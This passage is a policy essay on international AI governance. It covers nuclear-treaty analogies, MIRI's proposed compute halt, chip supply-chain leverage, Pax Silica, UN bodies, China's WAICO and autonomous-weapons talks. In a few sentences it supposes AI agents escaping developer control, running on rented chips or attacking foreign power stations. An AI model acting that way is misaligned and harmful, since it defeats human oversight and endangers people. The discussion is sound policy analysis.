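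Hatz defends the nuclear comparison more modestly, arguing that it can be useful even where it fails, because people learn from seeing why an old policy would not work for AI. The Baruch Plan, for instance, suggests that China will reject any scheme that freezes an American lead. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues think the NPT became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both saw a benefit in stopping other countries from getting nuclear weapons. They doubt that the major powers will agree on AI until they have similar ideas of what stability would mean.

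The Chinese government could abruptly stop Chinese companies from giving away the weights of their models, much as the Soviet Union stopped sharing nuclear technology with China. The Soviet Union helped China build a nuclear industry in the 1950s, but it refused to hand over a sample bomb in 1959 and withdrew its experts the next year. China had to finish the work alone, which it did by 1964. People who had already downloaded Chinese models, however, would still have them in full.

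## Agreements that start with a few states and then bind others

The superpowers wrote most of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) between themselves and then persuaded or pressed other countries to join. Several proposals for AI would also start with a few founders and then add many more members. They differ mainly on who the founders would be and what would happen to countries that refuse to join.

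### Keeping the technology from others

*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery‑Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) classifies ways of governing a dangerous technology by who governs it and at what stage they step in. It begins with a small American drug company that used AI to search for toxic molecules. Within hours the company had 40,000 candidates, many predicted to be far deadlier than the nerve agent VX.

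They doubted that companies could govern themselves. An industry can shame a member that breaks its rules, but shame stops working when the reward for breaking them is large enough. After ChatGPT's success, for instance, Google said it would "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept in developing language models.

National standards are stronger because a government can punish companies that ignore them. Emery-Xu and his co-authors thought such standards were promising for AI products already in use, but weaker for the development and spread of new models. A government that slows its own developers may let a country with looser rules take the lead, so each government has a reason to relax its own rules.

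Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that nonproliferation combined with norms of use, which they call NPT+, is the only multilateral arrangement with a strong precedent for powerful technologies with military uses. Under NPT+, the countries that have the technology keep it, stop others from getting it and accept some limits on how they use it. The researchers found no clear case of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology for which they had no ready substitute.

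The history of arms control mostly supports them. When the superpowers gave up chemical weapons, they still had nuclear ones. The 1972 treaty limiting missile defences is a possible exception, though neither side had defences that worked well.

The United States and China have agreed on some norms for using AI, such as keeping humans in charge of nuclear launches. They have done much less to prevent its proliferation. China lets its companies publish the weights of their best models, and the United States aims its chip controls mainly at China, whose cooperation it would need.

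AI may also not follow the nuclear pattern for technical reasons. Unlike uranium, which specialists handle, AI is easy to copy and has billions of users. Inspection is also harder, because cyber weapons get most of their value from secrecy. Once inspectors list a country's hacking tools, the other side can repair the flaws those tools exploit, whereas counting bombs doesn't make them less destructive. However, the concentrated chip supply chain may make AI easier to govern.

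Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager thought it was too soon to choose between NPT+, intrusive monitoring of AI development everywhere, and an international monopoly, in which one organisation would control the most advanced AI. A monopoly would need less invasive monitoring, but states would give up some of their sovereignty.

Even a perfect NPT+ would let the leading countries keep building AI. It could keep a pandemic-capable model away from terrorists, but it would not prevent an American or Chinese developer from losing control of its own system. A treaty to prevent that would have to restrain the countries in charge of the treaty.

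### A halt led by Washington and Beijing

The most detailed plan of this kind comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that has long warned about superintelligence. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that nobody knows how to make superintelligence safe and that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify halting its development. The halt might last decades.

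They explain why a pause couldn't be limited to the United States and China. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but others continued, the next developer would probably need a couple of years. Open-weight models may have shortened that second period, since a developer in a third country can now start from a strong Chinese model, though it would still need enough chips to improve the model.

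The draft sets two limits on training and one on chips:

| What someone wants to do | Rule | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Train with more than 10^24 operations | Forbidden | GPT-4 took about 20 times as many, and DeepSeek's R1 about four times |
| Train with 10^22 to 10^24 | Needs approval and monitoring | 16 H100s would pass the lower limit in about 18 days |
| Train with less than 10^22 | Free | |
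| Keep chips equal to more than 16 H100s together | Only in a monitored facility | 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 |

The chip limit supports the training limits. Sixteen H100s running at 40% of their top speed would take about five years to perform 10^24 operations, so a group of chips too small to require monitoring can't complete a forbidden run in any useful time.

Better algorithms could undo this by getting more capability out of the same computing power. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes cheating harder to detect, and rely partly on interviews and whistleblowers to enforce the ban. This may be the hardest part to carry out, because a researcher can work out a new algorithm at home, without the space and electricity that chips require. American courts might also strike down a ban on publishing new algorithms.

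The plan would take effect in stages. First, intelligence agencies and police would help find the world's existing chips, which would be moved into monitored facilities. Meanwhile, officials would track new chips from the factory. Inspectors would have continuous physical access at first. Later, tamper-resistant features in the chips could replace some visits and let owners use their chips more freely.

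An executive council would run the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. It could admit other states that have significant power or special leverage over AI. The council would stay small so that it could change the rules quickly, but the proposal's aim is for those rules to bind as many countries as possible.

Countries that joined would get security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Those that stayed out could lose access to chips and chipmaking equipment, and might also face sanctions and visa bans. If an outsider still tried to build superintelligence, the coalition would disrupt its project. This resembles deterrence by sabotage, but with the two strongest powers acting together. They could probably do this to a small state without starting a major war, but disrupting a Russian project would be riskier because Russia has nuclear weapons.

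The plan faces serious practical objections, and its authors admit governments lack the political will to adopt it. The United States would have to give up its lead in AI, which both Trump and Bessent want to keep. About a million chips may also stay untraced. If they were all H100s, they would be enough for about 3,000 simultaneous 90-day training runs at the compute level the plan forbids.

The plan may also be late. It was meant to halt training before AI could automate AI research, but leading American developers already rely heavily on AI agents for research. A halt on training would leave those agents in use, so inspectors in a monitored data centre would have to tell an agent repairing a company's billing software from one designing a better training method.

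The council could abuse its power, too. Two governments would decide which research the rest of the world could do and who could have more than 16 chips. Either could call a foreign competitor's work dangerous, and neither would readily vote to punish itself. Scher and colleagues concede that their plan creates some openings for authoritarian rule, but think the present course creates more. Their view is plausible if superintelligence is close, because whoever controlled it could have far more power than any inspection agency. If it is distant or impossible, the council would be the greater threat to freedom.

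People would also give up any benefits more capable models could have brought, such as new medicines. The agreement would let them keep using current AI, which reduces the loss but doesn't remove it, especially over decades. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10% should accept very large losses to avoid it, but someone who puts it at one in a million should not, and might reasonably ask for safety tests instead.

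### Certifying whole countries

A less drastic approach is to let development continue but judge whether each country supervises it properly. In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies or individual models. Members would ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries and could refuse to sell those countries advanced chips.

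Aviation already works somewhat like this. The US Federal Aviation Administration rates foreign governments on how well they oversee their airlines. In May 2021 it downgraded Mexico, and Mexican airlines could not add flights to the United States until the country regained its rating in September 2023. The restriction applied even to well-run airlines, which gave them a reason to press their government to improve its oversight. An AI company in an uncertified country would have the same reason to press its government.

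Certification also spares the international body from inspecting thousands of companies, because each government supervises its own. But a country can pass a good law and neglect to enforce it, so the body would need to check regulators' work as well as their rules.

Import bans would be harder to apply to AI than to aircraft. A customs officer can identify a Mexican airliner, but a drug looks the same whether or not an uncertified model helped to design it. Members could withhold chips more easily, but this only works against countries that need chips from them. The largest countries are also a problem. The United States, for example, might fail a strict standard without a licensing law for training models. If the organisation certified it anyway, other countries would have little reason to respect the certificate.

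### What the middle powers can withhold

Middle powers, states other than the United States and China with real economic or technical strength, get their leverage from the chip supply chain. The Netherlands makes lithography machines, Taiwan manufactures chips, and South Korea makes memory. Japanese companies make most of the light-sensitive chemicals used to print the circuits, and Japan's Tokyo Electron makes nearly all the machines that apply those chemicals for extreme ultraviolet lithography.

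Together these countries could in principle slow both leaders, for example by supplying chips and equipment only to countries that accept inspections. Chips already in data centres would keep working, so the pressure would build over several years as the leaders tried to expand.

In practice, the countries that supply advanced chips and chipmaking equipment have more leverage over China than over the United States. The most advanced machines from the Dutch company ASML contain a light source made in San Diego, which gives the US government some control over their export. Taiwan, Japan and South Korea also depend on American military support. If Taiwan threatened to cut off Nvidia, it would risk losing the support of the country most likely to help defend it.

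A state can also lose its leverage by using it. In July 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, Japan tightened controls on exports to South Korea of three chemicals needed to make chips and screens. South Korean factories kept running, and the government spent heavily on finding other suppliers and developing its own. Using leverage can also provoke retaliation. In 2025, the Dutch government took powers to block decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands. China retaliated by stopping exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, which left carmakers short of simple but essential chips, and the Dutch government suspended its order in November.

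Some recent proposals call for middle powers to act anyway. *How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that they form a coalition without waiting for either superpower and use trade restrictions to draw in other countries. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposes that they pool resources to build their own advanced AI. At Davos in January 2026, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said his country was working with other democracies so that it would not have to "choose between hegemons and hyperscalers" (the giant cloud companies).

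These plans can conflict. A coalition that tries to stop superintelligence loses credibility if its members are racing to build frontier models. But without their own models, the members may depend on the companies they want to restrain. A shared project under strict safety rules could reconcile the two aims, although it would add another frontier developer.

Turbov sees hosting the meetings where states write rules as a gentler form of influence. ASEAN works with Washington on technical standards, with Beijing on its governance initiative and with Delhi on infrastructure, without adopting any one power's programme. He also points to the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries. The principles were non-binding in 2019, and by 2024 the G20 had endorsed them as a baseline. They spread because they required little, so their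 success is better evidence about how to draft shared principles than about how to restrain a superpower.

The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* of 10 November 2026 takes a similarly broad view, holding that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks of frontier models alone (Government.nl, 2026). Five days later, ten governments signed a declaration in San Francisco that focused much more on protecting their supply chains from hostile control.

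### The American supply-chain pact

The San Francisco Declaration belongs to Pax Silica, a coalition that the United States launched in December 2025 to secure the minerals, chips, energy and transport that AI needs. The European Union, Germany, the Netherlands and Greece joined in June 2026, according to Evertiq's *EU ansluter sig till Pax Silica för AI och halvledare* (2026). Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* counts 24 member countries after that month's summit, plus the European Union and Taiwan.

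The United States signed the November declaration with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. According to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), it covers two kinds of asset. "Sensitive technologies" include software, materials, knowledge and manufacturing capabilities whose theft or transfer could give a hostile actor a military or economic advantage. "Critical infrastructure" includes ports, energy networks and digital platforms. The signatories proposed five working groups and called for stronger enforcement of national rules that protect these assets.

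The AI supply chain security declaration has no common list of controlled technologies and creates no binding export rules, according to Ifeng's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026). Taiwan and the Netherlands, which control two of the most important steps in making AI chips, were not among the ten signatories. Citing the Financial Times, Ifeng reported that the Netherlands, Germany, Sweden and the European Commission would probably sign within days. Ifeng also reported that some EU members feared the broad rules would limit Europe's freedom to set its own technology policy.

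Washington offers partners some rewards. It said in March that it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, and in August it invited bids for a cargo-checking system, starting in Panama, that would speed up approved shipments. The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026) describes a planned "Pax Pass" for partners that ship valuable AI goods. But Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (2026) could not establish how much of the $250 million Congress had approved or officials had spent.

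Signing doesn't guarantee better access to chips, either. The day after Singapore signed, the US Commerce Department included it in the new chip-licensing rule. Countries that see a partner treated this way may doubt the value of membership.

The declaration doesn't name China, but Beijing took it as aimed at China. On 16 November a reporter asked the Foreign Ministry whether it would affect the coming meeting between Xi and Trump. Spokeswoman Mao Ning replied that AI was the common wealth of humanity and that countries should not form closed, exclusive circles, according to Yicai's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理 不应当搞封闭排他小圈子* (2026). She added that the two sides were in contact about the meeting. Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) attacked the declaration more sharply, warning that excluding China would raise costs, slow innovation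 and make the members' own companies lose customers.

China has a fair point about exclusion, though it is also gathering its own partners through bilateral agreements and a new AI organisation. The newspaper insists that a few countries cannot set limits for everyone, but that principle would also rule out an executive council run by Washington and Beijing.

### When joining pays

A country has reason to join a club if

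*M* + *B* > *C* + *R*,

where *M* is the trade it would lose by staying out, *B* is the value of any rewards, including greater safety, *C* is the cost of complying and *R* is what it would lose if countries outside the club retaliated.

Suppose ten countries have AI companies, each of which sells equally in all ten. A club shuts outsiders out of its members' markets and offers no other reward, and nobody retaliates. Complying with the club's rules would cost one outsider 25% of its sales, a second 35%, a third 45% and the rest more than 60%. If three countries start the club, the first outsider joins, because staying out would cost it 30%. The club then has four members and staying out costs 40%, so the second joins, and then the third. The club stops growing at six members, because staying out then costs the remaining countries 60%, which is less than complying would. If only two countries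 had started it, staying out would have cost 20% and nobody would have joined.

The incentives change if the four countries outside form a rival club that shuts out members of the first. Each of the three recruits would then lose 40% of its sales by staying in the first club, plus its compliance costs, or 50% of its sales by leaving. All three would do better to leave. A club can therefore lose the countries that were hardest to attract, even if its own rules stay the same.

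The club's demands also affect whether a rival forms. The Financial Action Task Force judges countries by their controls on money laundering, and China has been a member since 2007. COCOM, the Western allies' Cold War export-control committee, existed to keep strategic technology from communist countries, so the Soviet Union couldn't gain admission by improving its customs checks. COCOM dissolved in 1994, and Russia became a founding member of the looser arrangement that replaced it.

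Pax Silica so far looks more like COCOM. In remarks published by the Hudson Institute, Jacob Helberg, the American official who leads it, described a growing coalition of capable partners that would each contribute their own expertise. That is a sensible way to choose suppliers, but a safety agreement most needs to include the countries whose developers might cause a disaster, such as China. The name also suggests a hierarchy. Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* points out that phrases like "Pax Romana" mean peace under a dominant power. Washington could make the pact more useful for safety by publishing standards for secure data centres and model testing, and offering chips to any country that met them.

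Countries may also join because they fear a neighbour more than they dislike the rules. Argentina and Brazil refused for decades to join the NPT. In the 1980s, as civilian governments replaced military ones, they began visiting each other's nuclear sites, and in 1991 they set up a joint inspectorate. Argentina joined the treaty in 1995 and Brazil in 1998. Two neighbours that distrust each other's AI programmes, such as India and Pakistan, could similarly start by opening a few data centres to each other before any global inspectorate exists.

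## What global institutions exist and what they can do

No international body inspects AI companies or data centres. In 2026 the United Nations (UN) put two AI bodies to work, a scientific panel and a yearly dialogue among governments, and China founded a separate organisation in Shanghai. All three can bring people together and spread knowledge about AI, but none can demand a company's records or penalise a state.

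### A panel of scientists

The UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its forty experts summarise existing research and do not test models themselves. The panel's *Preliminary Report*, published on 1 July 2026, gives as its central warning that safeguards can't keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. It also describes a dilemma for governments, which need evidence to regulate AI well but may get clear evidence too late to act on it.

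The panel reports every year and can publish shorter briefs in between. The UN's climate panel takes six or seven years to complete each round of reports. At that pace, a study begun when OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019 would have finished in about 2026, long after GPT-2 was obsolete.

Governments approve the climate panel's summaries, which slows the work but makes the findings harder for them to dispute. The AI panel is more independent. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* reports that developing countries wanted governments to have some say in the panel's administration and a bigger role in choosing its experts, while richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. The panel can therefore publish quickly, but a government that dislikes a finding can ignore it.

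Companies may influence the panel too, since four of the forty experts work mainly for large American technology firms. These four probably know more about frontier models than most of the other panel members, but they also have a conflict of interest.

A more serious weakness is that the panel has no right to see unreleased models. The US National Security Agency reportedly examines some of them, so it may know more about the most advanced models than the UN's scientists do.

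### A yearly conference

The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, brought together more than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026). It was the first forum on AI governance open to every state under a General Assembly mandate. The United Nations describes it as a place to discuss cooperation and share good practice, so governments don't negotiate treaties there.

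The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, who chaired the meeting, published an 18-page summary in September. They found that states still disagreed about the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", which are most of the issues a treaty would have to settle. Protecting children from AI was one of the themes that stood out, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026).

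Participants were divided on human rights. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI governance to rest on human rights law. Japan, Türkiye, and the Group of 77 and China, which speaks for most developing countries, did not mention human rights in their statements. EJIL: Talk! also found very little in the statements about which forum should keep AI from threatening peace. It found that universal access to AI was a recurring theme, and that the Dialogue could produce some commitments on it.

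Expanding access to AI may be hard to combine with keeping it safe. Countries that want the UN to help them get better chips and models won't readily accept rules that deny them the most dangerous ones. The Non-Proliferation Treaty dealt with a similar conflict by offering civilian nuclear technology to countries that agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons, and an AI treaty might need a comparable trade.

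The ambassadors of South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis will chair the second Dialogue in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. They also have to get governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). Those understandings will feed into a UN review in September 2027. Governments are very unlikely to agree on inspectors if they can't agree on priorities.

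### China's organisation in Shanghai

On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Eight more signed within weeks, and by November China's Foreign Ministry counted 38 founding members.

Under the WAICO agreement, a Council makes decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. Any state can join. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists three priorities: helping developing countries build AI skills, matching countries that need AI with suppliers, and supporting the UN. China's state broadcaster reported that membership would not unnecessarily constrain a country's AI development. This makes WAICO easy to join but unlikely to restrain anyone, including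 China.

China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Three days later, the Foreign Ministry said China was the first country to ratify it, Yicai reported. No other country appears to have done so yet.

The first 37 signatories include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa. The United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, India and every member of the European Union did not sign. The 37 have about 3.3 billion people, or two-fifths of the world's population. SESEC repeats a Chinese estimate of nearly half, which is too high. Of the 37, only China has a company near the frontier of AI, so even a strict WAICO rule would restrain few frontier developers beyond those Beijing can already restrain by itself.

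The organisation could still influence which technology its members use. If Chinese companies supply the models and train the officials, members will probably adopt Chinese technical standards too. American policy may make Chinese suppliers more attractive. Indonesia, Malaysia and Brazil signed, and in November the United States began requiring licences to send advanced chips to each of them.

### Rules for autonomous weapons

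The UN has gone further towards writing rules for military AI, though slowly. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states, restricts weapons such as booby traps and blinding lasers. More than a decade ago, its members began discussing autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention.

On 21 November 2026, states at a UN arms conference in Geneva told a group of government experts to draft an international instrument on autonomous weapons in 2027 and 2028. They did not decide whether it will be binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called the result a "significant step forward", but the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate a binding treaty.

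Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other countries wanted to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that the existing laws of war already cover these weapons. Because the members decide by consensus, a few objections were enough to block the stronger mandate.

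Russia has a point, since the laws of war already forbid attacks that don't distinguish soldiers from civilians, whatever the weapon. But those laws don't limit how long, or over how large an area, a machine may search for targets before a person has to approve an attack, and a new treaty could set those limits.

Two days before the Geneva decision, Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen to keep humans involved in military decisions:

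| | Trump and Xi's pledge | Geneva decision |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Two months after the leaders announced an AI dialogue | More than ten years of talks, with two years of drafting to come |
| Detail | A general principle, which the two governments describe differently | No rules yet, but a mandate to draft a full text |
| Reach | Two countries' armed forces | 128 states, including the United States, China and Russia |
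| Legal force | None | Undecided |

The pledge applies sooner but leaves out Russia and Ukraine, which have used drones in war on an enormous scale. The Geneva text could cover them and settle the questions the pledge leaves open, such as what counts as human involvement. But after two more years of work, it could also be as vague as the pledge.

Consensus gets harder as more members join. If each of 128 states has an independent 1% chance of blocking a text, the chance that none blocks it is 0.99^128, or 28%. With two states it would be 98%. But a smaller meeting helps little if the reluctant states have to attend. If the United States and Russia each had an independent 50% chance of refusing, talks between the two would succeed only 25% of the time.

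States that want stricter rules can also negotiate outside the forum. In 1996 the convention's members tightened their rules on landmines but could not agree to ban them. Canada then invited willing governments to negotiate a ban separately, and 122 states signed the resulting treaty in December 1997. Many countries destroyed their stocks, and the legal trade in landmines nearly ended. But the United States, Russia and China never joined, and in 2025 five members that border Russia decided to leave. A treaty on autonomous weapons without the great powers could likewise stigmatise the weapons without binding the armies most likely to use them.

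### Which jobs need every country

"Global governance" covers several jobs, and they don't all need the same members. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) outlined four kinds of institution, one each for scientific consensus, standards and monitoring, access to technology, and safety research. The jobs in the table overlap with these:

| Job | Who has to take part | Main body for AI today |
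|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus | Scientists whom many governments trust | UN panel |
| Standards | The main developers and largest markets | Several standards organisations |
| Monitoring | Every state with enough chips to break the rules | None |
| Emergency response | Nearly every state | None, apart from the US–China incident channel |
| Sharing benefits | A few suppliers, and any state that wants help | WAICO and UN programmes |
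| Enforcement | States that control chips, markets or armed force | None |

Standards can spread without a global vote. A company that wants to sell its model in the European Union must meet EU rules, wherever it is based. Selling that same model everywhere may then be cheaper than maintaining two versions.

Inspectors would need access to only a few countries to monitor a high limit on training runs, but a low limit would require access to dozens, including some with no AI company of their own.

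Emergency response comes closest to needing every country's participation, because an AI agent that escapes its developer's control could run on rented chips anywhere. World Health Organization (WHO) rules offer a model. Almost every state has accepted a duty to report a disease outbreak of possible international concern within 24 hours of assessing it. But the duty doesn't guarantee prompt reports. In December 2019 the WHO learned of a pneumonia of unknown cause in Wuhan from a notice on the city health commission's website rather than from a formal report. An AI equivalent would need people who look for signs of trouble without waiting for governments to report it.

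Enforcement may work better with fewer states involved, because a body that includes every state also includes the offender and its allies, who can delay or weaken a penalty. An inspectorate open to all states could establish the facts and leave punishment to those that can cut off the offender's chips or trade.

### Arguments for global bodies

Supporters of global bodies often argue that a disaster could begin in any country. No country can address AI's risks or opportunities alone, as the United Nations says, but that doesn't mean all of them have to act together. A limit on large training runs would be no weaker without Tuvalu, but it would be much weaker if a country with cheap electricity and no rules stayed out and attracted the world's least careful developers. Since chips can move in months and treaties take years, it helps to have most countries in the system before anyone builds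 in a country like that.

Another argument, about legitimacy, is that if rules bind people everywhere, their governments should have some say in writing them. The United States and China together have about a fifth of the world's population, and China does not hold competitive national elections. The Center on International Cooperation thinks the UN's main advantage is that it brings countries together on formally equal terms.

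Giving every state an equal vote doesn't make an institution democratic. In the General Assembly, Tuvalu, with about ten thousand people, has the same vote as India, with 1.4 billion, and many of the governments voting were never freely elected. The practical case for including more countries is stronger, because a government that had no part in writing a rule has less reason to spend money enforcing it. A chip-control system, for example, needs customs officers in many countries to do their jobs.

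Countries without frontier companies also have interests that the leading AI powers are likely to neglect. A government in East Africa may care less about superintelligence than about whether a model understands Swahili or whether a foreign supplier can cut off the AI its hospitals use. Washington and Beijing have little reason to spend time on this in bilateral talks. But they compete for such countries' support, and a poor country may get more by seeking rival offers from the two than from a UN programme. If Washington and Beijing made a joint deal to restrict AI, poorer countries would lose much of this bargaining power, and a global body would be one of the few places where they could object.

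Global bodies might also protect countries from domination by whoever leads in AI. An inspectorate that reported to all its members could warn them that a company or government was close to building a system that others couldn't defend against. It could not stop a superpower by itself, but a warning would give Japan, the Netherlands and other countries in the chip supply chain time to act together. They might otherwise learn about the system only when its owner used it.

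The opposite risk is that a global body becomes powerful enough to dominate. If an agency had the right to enter and shut down every data centre, governments would be tempted to seek control of its director. An agency that can only inspect and publish its findings is much safer, but it depends on others to act on them.

### Arguments against them

The most common complaint about global institutions is that they are slow. Autonomous weapons will develop for another two years while the Geneva experts finish drafting, and states may then take years more to ratify the result. But governments can move quickly after a shock. After the Chernobyl nuclear disaster in April 1986, they adopted a convention by the end of September that required countries to report such accidents. It helped that the International Atomic Energy Agency already existed and could host the talks.

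A treaty can also make later changes easy. Under the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, a two-thirds vote of members, including majorities of both developing and industrial countries, can tighten limits on chemicals the treaty already covers. The new limits bind even members that voted against them. An AI treaty would need a similar rule for limits on training compute, because better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed to train a dangerous model. If every cut in the limit required a new treaty and new ratifications, the limit would soon be useless.

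Critics also point out that global bodies can't punish powerful states, as Russia's vetoes in the Security Council have repeatedly shown. Agreements between two great powers don't have a court or a police force either, and depend on each side's ability to retaliate. The real disadvantage of a large body is that each member can wait for another to impose the penalty. Members could reduce this problem by agreeing in advance which chip exports they would stop if inspectors found a serious violation.

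Blocs of states could capture a global body. A government that censors its citizens might support standards that make censorship easier, and trade its vote on an unrelated matter for others' support. Large companies could also capture the body by supplying most of its experts. WAICO shows how one country can shape an institution from the start, since China proposed it, hosts it and was the first to ratify its agreement. Voting rules like the Montreal Protocol's, which require a majority in each of several groups of states, make capture harder, but they also slow decisions somewhat by giving each group a veto.

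The hardest objection to answer at present is that the United States opposes global governance of AI. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to control AI centrally. In January 2026 Washington announced that it would leave 66 international organisations, including the UN's climate panel. In February it voted against appointing the AI panel's forty experts, but the General Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2. Without American consent, an international inspectorate could not inspect most of the world's AI compute.

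Still, the refusal is only partial. American diplomats did not block the consensus in Geneva on drafting an instrument for autonomous weapons, though they opposed committing to make it binding. A later president may also take a different view. The United States never ratified the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, but it accepts most of the convention's rules on navigation because they suit its navy. Other countries could likewise develop testing and reporting rules that American companies find convenient, and hope that the United States joins later. This strategy is much more promising for accident reporting than for limits on training, which would make American companies lose their lead.

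### Dividing the work

Several proposals give different jobs to different bodies, so that a dispute over one doesn't stop the rest. *The AI Power Paradox* (2023), by the political scientist Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, proposes three arrangements. A global scientific body would advise governments on what AI can do and what risks it poses. The United States and China would manage their rivalry and limit the spread of dangerous systems through something like arms control. A Geotechnology Stability Board would deal with sudden disruptions caused by AI.

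They modelled this last body on the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 group of large economies set up in 2009 after the financial crisis. The board brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators, who warn one another about risks and coordinate what each does at home, but it cannot give orders to a bank or a government. Its AI counterpart could work the same way if, say, a new model suddenly made bank fraud much easier in dozens of countries.

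Bremmer and Suleyman also wanted AI companies to take part in governance, because companies control much of the technology. That would give officials faster access to technical knowledge, but also let companies influence the rules that restrain them. One compromise would require companies to supply information without giving them a vote.

Parts of this design now exist. The UN panel does much of what Bremmer and Suleyman wanted from a scientific body, and the United States and China have begun to talk. But the two governments have not agreed on any limits on the spread of AI, and nobody has created the stability board.

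In *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, argued that no single institution was likely to govern AI and that overlapping bodies would share the work. Political scientists call this arrangement a regime complex. Its drawback is forum shopping, in which a government takes each issue to the body whose rules suit it best. A government criticised in one forum for unsafe AI could point to its good standing in another.

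*Network architecture for global AI policy* (Brookings Institution, 2025), by Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, makes a more positive case for decentralisation. It argues that because AI changes quickly and affects many fields, a network of bodies that can experiment and learn from one another is better than a central authority. Government AI testing institutes already work somewhat like this. Nine countries and the European Union founded an international network for them in November 2024, and its members have tested models together. China is not a member, but Kenya is, and has also signed the Shanghai agreement, so it could pass testing methods between the two groups.

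A network of institutions suits some jobs better than others. If two scientific panels study the same danger independently and agree, governments have more reason to believe them. Two registers of the world's chips would be much less useful if the staff of each missed a shipment because they assumed the other had counted it. Emergency reporting needs a single contact, so that an engineer who discovers an AI agent attacking foreign power stations knows immediately whom to call.

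## Which arrangement fits which distribution of capability

Nobody knows how widespread advanced AI will be in five years, so several research groups have described various possible futures and considered what each would mean for governments.

### What the scenario studies vary

Around 2019, CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, described four possible worlds. In the first, the United States and its allies lead in chips, software and talent. In the second, China leads in all three. In the third, China leads only in software and talent, and in the fourth, only in chips. CSET thought the United States and its allies would probably keep their lead in most areas while China advanced in others, and this has proved roughly right.

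CSET concluded that "each scenario requires different governance arrangements", but it didn't say which arrangements fit which scenario. Its scenarios also vary who leads, but not how many hold the technology. If the lead in chips passes from one of two powers to the other, the new leader gets better terms in a deal, but the same number of governments have to sign it.

*The AI Balance of Power*, Segal's study for the Council on Foreign Relations, calls the AI world bipolar. In 2024 the United States produced forty notable models, China fifteen and Europe three. Segal thinks the gap between these two countries and the rest depends on the technology. If frontier models keep requiring huge amounts of energy, computing power and capital, and AI systems begin to improve themselves rapidly, the middle powers may never catch up. He also counts companies as powers in their own right, so he wants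 American strategy to prepare for an uncertain distribution of AI among states and other actors.

In the RAND report *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) used 26 expert interviews to develop eight scenarios for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. Several developers race closely in four of the scenarios, and one leads clearly in the other four. The four outcomes in each group are that AGI strengthens the United States, strengthens its adversaries, weakens both or never arrives. Pavel and colleagues conclude that the degree of centralisation is perhaps the most important factor.

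Only one of the eight scenarios has a treaty that restricts AGI. In "The Corked Bottle", an AI accident damages critical infrastructure, and governments respond by limiting AGI development and admitting inspectors to their data centres. The United States and China sign, then keep developing AGI in secret because the checks are patchy. In the four scenarios with one clear leader, no treaty restrains that leader. AGI never arrives in one of those four, but because of war. The scenarios aren't forecasts, since Pavel and colleagues chose them for their large consequences. But they suggest that having few developers isn't enough for a treaty, and that it also helps if none of them is far ahead.

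### Two powers far ahead of everyone else

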